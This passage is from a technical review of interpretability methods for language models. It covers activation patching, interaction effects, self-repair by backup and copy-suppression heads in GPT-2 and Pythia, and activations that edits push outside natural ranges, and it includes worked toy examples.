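| 5.5 | Induction head, which helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover, which favours the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Patching in its clean activation raises the logit difference in favour of Mary by 2.575 in a sentence that otherwise gives no evidence for Mary. In the clean sentence, other heads also raise this difference, and replacing head 9.9 lowers it by only 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294.

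Noising head 9.6 improves the logit difference by 0.473, although the head was among the top three in Wang and colleagues' test. That test used path patching, which changed only direct contributions to the output, so later heads did not receive the change. In the new experiment, everything downstream ran on the altered residual stream.

Head 5.5 behaves like a component of the min network. Restoring its activation in the corrupted sentence has almost no effect, probably because that sentence contains neither Mary nor John, so the later heads can't copy either name. In the clean sentence, the name movers can copy Mary, and they depend on the information about which name is repeated.

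Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat the pure effect, which denoising measures, as the one that passes through the component alone, and the natural effect as including the interaction. But denoising also depends on the rest of the network, which it holds in its corrupted state, and one could rearrange the equation to start from the natural effect. They also did not find that denoising ranks heads better. Ranking by pure effect left eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name or prepare for its detection outside the top 26, the size of the known circuit, while noising placed all nine inside.

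### Why any component can interact with the rest

Let h be a component's output and r the rest of the residual stream at that point. Later layers receive only the sum of the two, so the score is some function f(r + h), where f stands for everything that the network computes afterwards. Patching the component replaces h but leaves r in place. If h′ and r′ are the values on the corrupted prompt, then

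interaction = f(r + h) − f(r + h′) − f(r′ + h) + f(r′ + h′)

Suppose that f is affine, which means that f(z) = w·z + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in its input plus a constant. Then each of the terms w·r, w·h, w·r′, w·h′ and b appears in the interaction as often with a plus sign as with a minus sign, and the interaction is zero. So the component makes the same difference whatever else is in the stream.

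The later layers of a real transformer are not affine. They rescale the stream, compute attention weights and pass sums through nonlinear functions, so the effect of h can depend on r. If changing the prompt changes both h and r, any component can have an interaction.

When A and B are each 0 or 1, the outputs of the two invented networks also depend only on the sum A + B. Capping the sum at 1 gives max(A, B), and subtracting 1 from it and replacing negative results with 0 gives min(A, B). The interaction is negative where f levels off and positive where the sum has to pass a threshold.

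### Why similar prompts hide the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved an upper limit on the size of the interaction for a smooth function f. The limit is the product of three quantities: how far changing the prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves the rest of the stream, and how sharply f curves in the region between the four runs. If the two prompts are similar, both movements are usually small, and their product is much smaller than either.

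For example, suppose that f(z) = z + z² and that h and r are both 0 on the corrupted prompt. If they are both 1 on the clean prompt, the pure effect is 2, the natural effect is 4 and the interaction is 2. If they are both 0.1, the pure effect is 0.11, the natural effect is 0.13 and the interaction is 0.02. Making h and r ten times smaller therefore makes the interaction a hundred times smaller and reduces it from half of the natural effect to about a sixth.

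They also compared the rankings of attention heads by noising and by denoising on several tasks. These are the rank correlations for GPT-2 small:

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names change places | 0.919 |
| Completing a span of years with a later year | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
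| IOI | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

Agreement was sometimes even lower in larger models. The correlation fell to 0.15 on IOI with three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 on the task with years in GPT-2 XL. In these cases, the direction of patching largely determines which heads a researcher would select as important.

Similar prompts can hide components as well as interactions. When the names in an IOI sentence are swapped, both versions still contain a repeated name in the same position. A head that only detects the repetition may have nearly the same activations on both, in which case patching it changes little. Noising with these prompts leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. When the prompts used for noising contain three unrelated names instead, one of those heads, 5.5, ranks second.

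Researchers often test methods for finding circuits on networks built with Tracr, a program that converts written instructions into transformer weights, because the correct circuit in these networks is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these networks and found that the interaction was practically zero for every component and input pair in 99 of them. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A method can therefore do well on these networks without being tested on the interactions that occur in trained ones.

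### Removing 144 heads does less damage than removing 26

Components can also interact when researchers patch them together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small together, again using sentences with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they noised all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. Noising every head reduced the logit difference less than noising the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

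They explain this by treating the circuit and the other 118 heads as two large components. Noising only the other 118 lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads help when the circuit is intact. If the effects added up, noising all 144 heads would have lowered it by 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual drop was about 2.52 smaller, and this gap is the interaction between the two groups. Once the circuit is gone, the other heads push the model towards the wrong name, and noising them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

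An interaction between components can also make their joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. On the task with years, replacing the output of one early MLP with its average over the corrupted prompts lowered the score by 0.374, and doing the same to the next MLP lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each MLP matters more when the other is replaced, so testing them one at a time understates their joint effect.

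The effects of single components therefore can't be added up to predict the effect of a group. A list of the components with the largest individual effects may also leave out components that matter only in combination. Testing every combination would settle this, but it is impractical because 144 heads have more than 10⁴³ subsets.

### Every patch can flip a decision when no ablation does

Patching and ablation can disagree even without interaction. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, using a construction whose smallest case takes only a few lines.

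Suppose a network computes a score by adding the outputs of two components. It gives one answer when the score is positive and another when it is negative. On input P, each component outputs 1, so the score is 2. On input N, each outputs −0.5, so the score is −1.

- Patching either component from P into the run on N gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The score is now positive, so the answer flips.
- Replacing either component with zero in the run on N gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The score is still negative, so the answer stays the same.

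Khemais proves that, for any number of components from two upwards, there are cases like this where patching any one of them flips the decision but ablating any one of them does not. A patch changes the score by the difference between the component's values on the two inputs (here 1.5), while zero ablation changes it by the component's value on the one input (here 0.5). In general, neither number limits the other.

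Because the score is a plain sum, the interaction is zero, and noising and denoising both have an effect of 1.5. The patching and ablation results differ only because of the replacement value. The difference also looks larger because the theorem is stated in terms of flipped answers. The ablation changes the score by a third as much as the patch does, but it flips no answers.

Khemais's ablations edit the weights, so they apply to every input, whereas a patch changes a single run. He shows that this difference doesn't matter for one component on one input, because removing a direction from the component's output matrix gives exactly the same result as removing it from the component's output. The value that ends up in the residual stream does matter.

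The disagreement also occurred in a small transformer that Khemais trained on a lookup task. Patching the output of one MLP flipped the answer in 85 per cent of 20 test pairs, but after he ablated the weights that produce this output, the model still answered 57 per cent of inputs correctly. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), he looked for the same pattern in IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model that was not trained for the experiment. He calls the result mixed because the disagreement appeared in most of the five cases he tested but was weak or absent in at least one. The theorem shows that the pattern is possible, but these two single-author preprints are little evidence of how common it is.

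### What each measurement supports

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave the replacement value, the reference distribution and the metric implicit. One metric can show an interaction that another would not. Suppose a model chooses between two names, and the logit difference is 0 on the corrupted prompt. On the clean prompt, two components each add 2 to that difference. Measured by logit difference, noising or denoising either component has an effect of 2, and the interaction is zero. But the probability of the right name rises from 50 per cent with neither component to 88 per cent with one and 98 per cent with both. Measured by probability, denoising a component has an effect of 38 percentage points and noising it has an effect of only 10, which makes the network look like the max network.

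Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the logit difference because components add to it directly, but it can mislead. On a corrupted prompt, the model may strongly favour the wrong name. A patch that merely disrupts the model will weaken that preference and so raise the logit difference, as if the patch had restored the right answer. They recommend checking each name's score separately.

With all the choices stated, the results for GPT-2 small support these causal claims:

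| Measurement | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Noising head 9.9 | On IOI sentences, giving the head its activation from a matched sentence with three unrelated names lowers the logit difference by 0.294 on average. |
| Denoising head 9.9 | On sentences with three unrelated names, giving the head its activation from the matched IOI sentence raises the logit difference between that sentence's two names by 2.575 on average. |
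| Interaction for head 9.9 | The head's effect on the logit difference is 2.281 smaller when the rest of the network starts from the IOI sentence than when it starts from the matched one. |
| Noising the 26 heads of the circuit | On IOI sentences, giving all 26 heads their activations from the matched sentence lowers the logit difference by 4.75 on average. |

A claim based on zero or mean ablation takes the same form, with zeros or a stated average as the replacement. "Head 9.9 is needed for IOI" is shorthand for a noising result, and "head 9.9 is enough for IOI" is shorthand for a denoising result. Neither result implies the other, so some researchers now measure both. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) patches in both directions and scores each set of heads on how much of an effect it removes and how much it restores. Its comparison of methods for choosing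 the heads shows a trade-off between removal and restoration.

These claims are also about averages. Head 9.9's noising effect has a mean of 0.294, but the confidence interval that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 across sentence pairs, twice the mean. To find out whether the head mattered for the answer to one sentence, a researcher has to make the edit on that sentence.

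## Self-repair: when removing an important component changes little

An attention head can be important even if ablating it hardly changes the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output in the IOI task. The average logit difference on their sentences fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because other heads made up most of the loss.

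Ablating a component also changes the outputs of later components that take its output as input. These changes can offset part of the damage, which is called self-repair. A small effect can therefore mean either that the component did little, or that it did a lot and later components compensated for its absence.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers of causation studied this problem long before researchers began ablating neural networks. On the simplest counterfactual theory, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) explains how two well-known difficulties with this theory apply to neural networks.

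Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the theory implies that neither rock broke it. This is *overdetermination*. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's passes through the place where the bottle was. Suzy's rock is plainly the cause, but the bottle would still have broken without it.

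A small invented network illustrates how preemption appears in ablation experiments. Components A and B both output 1, and later layers compute A + B × (1 − A).

| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B removed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the unmodified run, all of the output comes from A, and B is multiplied by zero. These four runs give the same outputs as the max(A, B) network in the previous section, where neither component blocks the other. Ablation results alone therefore can't distinguish preemption from overdetermination. Telling them apart requires looking at how the unmodified network produces its output.

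Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption and says that simple ablations would find A but miss B. This is true only if B doesn't fully compensate for the loss of A. In the invented network, removing A changes nothing, so testing one component at a time misses both. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) has a similar example in a diagram of idealised neurons. Switching off the neuron that caused another to fire leaves the outcome unchanged because a third neuron acts as a backup.

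Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with the same function usually add to one another's effect, so removing any one of them makes some measurable difference. However, there was already evidence of preemption.

### Other heads take over

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small by removing the three name movers together and remeasuring the other heads' direct effects on the logit difference. They listed eight heads whose direct effect then exceeded 2 per cent. Gong and colleagues later found that the combined direct contribution of these eight heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed.

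Self-repair can occur without dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero and so can discourage a network from depending on any single part. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's most likely next token. The second was how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts (15 per test). For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by more, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also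 disrupt later layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer at a time and recomputed every later layer's direct contribution. In their main examples, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. They admit the comparison isn't exact, because the ablation still lowers the logit on average.

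The late MLP layers also compensated. They lowered the preferred token's logit in the unmodified model, but lowered it less after the ablation, which left the logit higher than it would have been from the loss of layer 18 alone. Later layers can therefore offset a loss either by raising the answer's logit or by lowering it less.

### Opposition that fades with its target

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained how one source of opposition works. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of the right name in the IOI task, which had seemed odd. They found that on ordinary web text, the head corrects a common mistake. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" just because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

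To check how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they removed everything else the head does. This preserved 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions, where 100 per cent is the effect of replacing the head's whole direct contribution with an average.

Copy suppression leads to self-repair without any component taking over the missing function. In an IOI sentence, the name movers promote "Mary", and heads 10.7 and 11.10 then lower the logit of "Mary". Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress, so these heads lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues compared the direct contribution of every later head before and after removing the name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39 per cent of the total change. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which had contributed little before and now supported the right name. They found that these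 backup heads work by a different mechanism.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, give an exact account of where the repair comes from. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name and split the result as follows:

fall in logit difference = direct contribution removed − release of suppression − backup response − effect of rescaling

"Release" is the reduction in copy suppression. The backup response is the net change in the direct contributions of all other heads and MLPs. The last term arises because transformers rescale the residual stream before computing the logits.

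When ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were zeroed, self-repair offset 0.97 logits of the loss. The backup response supplied 0.51 of this and release 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling. The suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41 in the unmodified model, so release had already removed most of their effect. When twenty or more heads were zeroed, the backup response was at least twice as large as release.

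Gupta and colleagues also tested whether these responses matter to the output. They ablated the retrieval heads but held selected responding heads at the values they had in the unmodified run. The rest of the network could still respond. These are the average results, in logits, for three models from the Pythia family, a series of language models trained on the same data:

| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
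|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

Someone who ablated these heads in the smallest model would see the logit difference rise slightly and might conclude that the heads do nothing useful. But if the responding heads are held fixed, the logit difference falls by 0.728. In the 12-billion-parameter model, most of the loss reaches the output even when the responding heads are free to change, partly because that model has less suppression to release (0.2 logits, against 1.1 in the smallest).

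The larger model's backups still matter. Holding 34 of the responding heads fixed increased the damage by about 0.30, even though the net change in direct contributions from the model's other attention heads was only 0.07 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in different heads may partly cancel in the net figure, but they did not test this. All of these results come from IOI sentences built from templates, but they show that a null result in a small model may not hold for a larger one in the same family.

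### Repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair outside special tasks. They ablated single attention heads in several families of models, on text like that used in training, by substituting the head's output from unrelated text. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the logit of the correct token − change in the head's direct contribution to it

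If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct contribution on a token had no clear relation to the effect of the ablation. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that the model repairs a fixed share, such as 70 per cent, of every head's contribution.

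Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to LayerNorm, the operation that rescales the residual stream. LayerNorm divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains is amplified. For a head with no components after it except this rescaling,

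change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head's contribution changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2 per cent change in scale repairs 0.19 of the 0.5 without any change in the other components' outputs.

They checked the direction of this effect for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head contributed most. The stream became shorter on 90.66 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, on 98.75 per cent when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros. So the amount of self-repair depends partly on the replacement value. Overall, they estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of the repair of direct contributions.

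The MLPs accounted for another part of the self-repair. Certain neurons cancel some of what earlier components wrote, and they cancel less when a head has been removed. Rushing and Nanda call this effect anti-erasure. A few neurons account for most of this effect on any one prompt, but they differ between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

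### Looking for backups after removing the main heads

The usual way to rank components is to score each one in the unmodified network. Gong and colleagues prove that this can fail completely for backups. In the invented network above, add a component C that also outputs 1 but is always multiplied by zero. B and C now have the same activation. Removing either one alone has no effect, and neither does changing either one slightly. Any score based only on these three kinds of information must give B and C the same value, although B can take over from A and C can't. (Someone who read the weights could tell them apart.)

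Conditional co-ablation compares each candidate component's effect in two states of the network. The researcher has to supply a *primary set*, the components she already thinks are responsible for the behavior being studied.

1. Remove the candidate from the intact network and record how all the logits change.
2. Restore the candidate, remove the primary set and record the logits. These are the new baseline.
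3. Remove the candidate as well and record the change from this baseline.
4. Compute the size of the two changes and subtract the size in step 1 from the size in step 3.

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the unmodified model. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no change, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same. The final score measures how much removing the primary set increases the candidate's effect on the output, and it includes every interaction between the candidate and that set. In the invented network, if A is the primary set, B's effect on the output grows from 0 to 1 when A is removed, and C's stays at 0.

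Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small. With the three name movers as the primary set, they ranked the other 141 heads and checked how high the eight known backups placed. The ranking had an AUROC of 0.941, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best ranking computed from the intact network had an AUROC of 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, gave at most 0.767.

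The comparison somewhat favours methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing them too. A score closer to their procedure, the change in each head's direct contribution, did better still at 0.971, but it requires knowing in advance which two names to compare. Because only eight of the 141 heads count as correct, a method can also have a high AUROC and still rank many wrong heads near the top. On average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.557, while the best intact score reached 0.098.

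Two controls make the result more convincing. Gong and colleagues generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal did. With these as the primary sets, the average AUROC was only 0.40, so the method does not simply find heads that respond to any disturbance of that size. They also repeated the main test with the rescaling factors fixed at their original values. The AUROC rose to 0.983, and the known backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth, so rescaling cannot explain why these heads stand out.

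The heads that the method ranked highest take part in the repair. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact network, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads in the same way lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

The evidence outside this one circuit is weaker. The score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, some on IOI and some on repeated sequences, but the average rank correlation across the twelve was only 0.123. In each of eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads. In five of the eight, it also worked better than adding the next most relevant heads.

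### Did the backup switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components already respond to the main component in the unmodified model, usually by opposing it, and that removing the main component ends this opposition. On this account, the word "backup" is misleading because it suggests a component that stays idle until something fails.

A single ablation can't test this because it gives only two points, before and after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal by degrees. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, they identified a *core* of one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set the core's activation as follows:

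activation = midpoint of the pair + dose × (original activation − midpoint)

At a dose of 1, the activation is unchanged. At 0, it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the value from the other statement.

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of (0 − 4) / (6 − 4) = −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its size. On the false statement, the dose is (0 − 4) / (2 − 4) = 2, which doubles the signal. Zero ablation doesn't remove the information in either case. Replacing the activation with an average of 4 does remove it for this pair, but another pair might have a different midpoint.

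Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later direction contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. (A direction here is the fixed vector that a neuron or part of a head writes to the residual stream.) They found that

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

This is their affine law. They call a direction a *counterweight* if its slope is negative and a *relay* if its slope is positive. For example, with a baseline of 1 and a slope of −1.5, a direction's contribution is −0.5 in the unmodified model and 1 when the core's signal is removed. Someone who saw only these two values might think a backup had switched on.

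The core could affect 81 of the selected directions. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested it at ½ and −½, with a typical error of 9 per cent of the direction's full range of response. This is good evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal is almost gone, because such a switch would have produced a bend. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a straight line.

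The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, the range between the core's natural activations on the two statements. Beyond a full reversal, the response levels off. This limits how far the law applies to earlier studies, since zero ablation may well fall outside the range, as it did in the example.

A negative slope also doesn't show that a direction was opposing the answer. With a baseline of 2 and a slope of −1.5, the direction would contribute 0.5 in the unmodified model and 2 without the signal. It is a counterweight by definition, but it behaves as a partly active backup would. Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten IOI heads they could test in GPT-2 small follow the law and that all seven are counterweights, but some of the seven could still be backups in the ordinary sense. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew step by step as they removed more of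 the name movers, which also fits both descriptions.

A test by Gupta and colleagues suggests that copy-suppression heads and backup heads should still be distinguished. They removed the retrieval heads' output only from what selected later heads read, while every other component still received it. The copy-suppression heads suppressed less, as expected if they read the retrieved name directly. The selected backup heads hardly responded, or contributed slightly less, so they seem to respond mainly to changes that other components pass on. Both kinds of response may be proportional to the missing signal, but they reach the output by different routes.

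Ahmad and colleagues also attribute less to LayerNorm than Rushing and Nanda do, at most 4.5 per cent of the response they examined compared with possibly 30 per cent. These figures don't necessarily conflict. Rescaling causes repair when an edit shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged a neuron's activation for its value on a similar statement, which may not shorten it, whereas Rushing and Nanda substituted outputs from unrelated text. Gupta and colleagues substituted zeros in GPT-2 XL, where LayerNorm's share works out at about 14 per cent.

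### Three backups that do not respond

Four of the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small behave much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether the effects of these four heads grow when the name movers are gone by noising each head twice, first with the name movers intact and then with them already noised. For three of the four (heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0), the effect changed by at most 0.02.

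Other heads' effects on the logit difference did change in response. The effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2 went from −0.36 to 0.24. The largest of these changes was in head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, whose effect went from −1.25 to 0.27.

Differences in ablation method might explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used the outputs from a single matched sentence of that type. Gong and colleagues describe ablation as setting a head's output to zero. Rushing and Nanda found that such choices can change how much repair occurs.

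But the studies also used different definitions of a backup. Wang and colleagues required a head's direct effect to be large enough *after* the removal, so a head whose effect did not change could meet the criterion. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the change in a head's total effect, including its effect through later components. Gong and colleagues measured growth in a head's effect on the whole vocabulary. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 could therefore count as backups under Wang and colleagues' criterion without having responded to the removal. They may be weaker name movers that work alongside the main three. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by denoising, the four backups that resemble name movers came between 4th and 12th, so they can promote the right name on their own.

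These studies differ in their replacement values, definitions and scores, so we can't tell from their results how much each difference contributes to the disagreement. To measure the effect of the replacement value, a researcher could test the same eight heads on the same sentences with the same score, and change only that value.

### What a null result supports

If ablating a head leaves the logit difference unchanged, then on the inputs tested and with the replacement used, the rest of the network can produce that difference without the head's usual output. This may be enough to justify deleting that one head to make the model smaller. It does not justify deleting every head that gives a null result, because two of them may be each other's backups, like A and B in the invented network. It also does not show that the ablated head did nothing in the unmodified run.

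She can check for hidden importance without another ablation by computing the head's direct contribution in the unmodified run. If ablating the head changed little, a large contribution suggests self-repair. A small one is less informative, because the head may work mainly through later components. Denoising can also help, as it did for head 9.9 in the previous section, because the other heads then run on a corrupted prompt and may be unable to supply the right answer. More generally, Mueller recommends both removing a component where it is active and activating it where it is not.

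A more direct test is to repeat the ablation while holding later heads at their original outputs, as Gupta and colleagues did. If an effect appears, those heads were masking it. Holding the rescaling factors constant as well would show whether LayerNorm was responsible. The drawback of these tests is that a network with some heads held and others free to change is in a state it might never reach without intervention.

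For joint ablations, she can treat the head as the primary set and use conditional co-ablation to rank possible backups. She should then remove the head together with the highest-ranked candidates and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as that sum. She also needs a control, because removing many heads can harm the model for unrelated reasons. She could remove the same candidates together with a different head of similar depth and effect. If the extra damage appears only with the original head, the candidates were probably compensating specifically for that head.

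If the joint ablations also show no extra damage, that is stronger evidence that the head is unimportant, but only for the combinations she tried. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, few enough to test them all, and 487,344 sets of three. Testing every pair would still not have fully exposed the name movers, because there are three of them and several other heads do some of their work when they are removed.

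## Activations that no ordinary input produces

Researchers who treat the result of an edit as evidence about the unedited network must assume that the edited state is realistic, meaning that the network could plausibly have reached it on some input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that causal interventions depend on this assumption and that researchers often do not test it.

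An edited state can be unrealistic in several ways:

- One value lies outside its natural range. Grant and colleagues cite patching experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.
- Each value is natural by itself, but the values never occur together.
- No prompt produces exactly this state, although some prompt may produce one very close to it.

A combination of activation values that no natural input produces can mislead even when none of the values is extreme. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a layer receives four numbers and computes h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and the network decides by the sign of the result. On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so they cancel and the decision depends on h₃ and h₄. One input gives (1, 1, 1, 1), with a score of 1, and another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), with a score of −1. Patching only h₂ from the second run into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with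 a score of −1. The decision flips because the patch makes h₂ differ from h₁, which never happens on a natural input, but the flip could be misread as evidence that the network normally decides by h₂. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

### Two natural points and a point outside the circle

Patching natural values can also take an activation outside the region that natural activations occupy. Suppose that for one class of inputs, a component's activations fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural activations on the edge of the disc. If a researcher keeps the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other, she gets (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

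√(r² + r²) = r√2

which is about 41 per cent further out than any natural activation.

This shows that some patches leave the disc, but not how many. If natural activations fill the disc evenly and the researcher picks pairs at random, each patch has a ½ − 4/π² chance of leaving, or about 9.5 per cent. A large experiment would almost certainly include some patches that do.

Grant and colleagues also prove, more generally, that patching by coordinates can never take activations out of a region that contains every combination of the values its coordinates take separately. Among convex regions, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, so even a tilted box fails. The individual coordinates of a residual stream have no special status, so there is little reason to expect natural activations there to fill such a box.

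### Measuring the gap in language models

To see whether this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues compared edited and natural activations for three common methods.

*Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. A later study repeated Feng and Steinhardt's experiment on how models link entities to their attributes, using every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

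A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that researchers train to describe each activation with a small number of features and then rebuild the activation from those features. Grant and colleagues compared 2,000 rebuilt activations with the originals at layer 25 of the same model.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) tests whether a network works like a simple program written by the researcher. It learns a change of coordinates in which one subspace should carry one variable of the program, then swaps the contents of that subspace between runs. If the subspace carries the variable, the network should give the same answer as the program gives after the same swap. The DAS experiment used 1,000 vectors from a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

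Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other, even where the edits changed the network's behaviour as intended. An edit can therefore produce the predicted answer even if the internal state it creates isn't natural. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are invalid, because later layers may not respond to the difference.

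### Differences that later layers ignore

If a matrix W turns a vector v into zeros, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

so adding v makes no difference to anything that reads h only through W. Steering along the second number in the first invented network was a case like this. It created a vector that neither sentence produced, but the logit difference stayed the same.

Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless, and they extend the idea from matrices to everything the network computes afterwards. For example, suppose later layers respond only to the sign of one quantity, whose size normally rises and falls with a second quantity. Patching in a small positive value for a large one, while leaving the second quantity unchanged, creates a combination that never occurs naturally. The output stays the same because the sign is still positive.

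Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. Two layers may respond to an unnatural value in ways that cancel out before the output. This doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it does affect a claim about what the first of those layers computes. A researcher may also create an unnatural combination of values on purpose, for instance by changing one number alone to show that the network ignores it.

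### A flipped answer from a silent unit

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a dormant pathway, which they call a hidden pathway, or if it causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. They built a small network to show how this can happen. A layer receives four numbers, and three units compute

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

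unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural inputs. A researcher subtracts the average class-B vector from the average class-A vector, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds this difference to each class-B vector.

| Case | Vector | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, input 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
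| A, input 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, input 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, input 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
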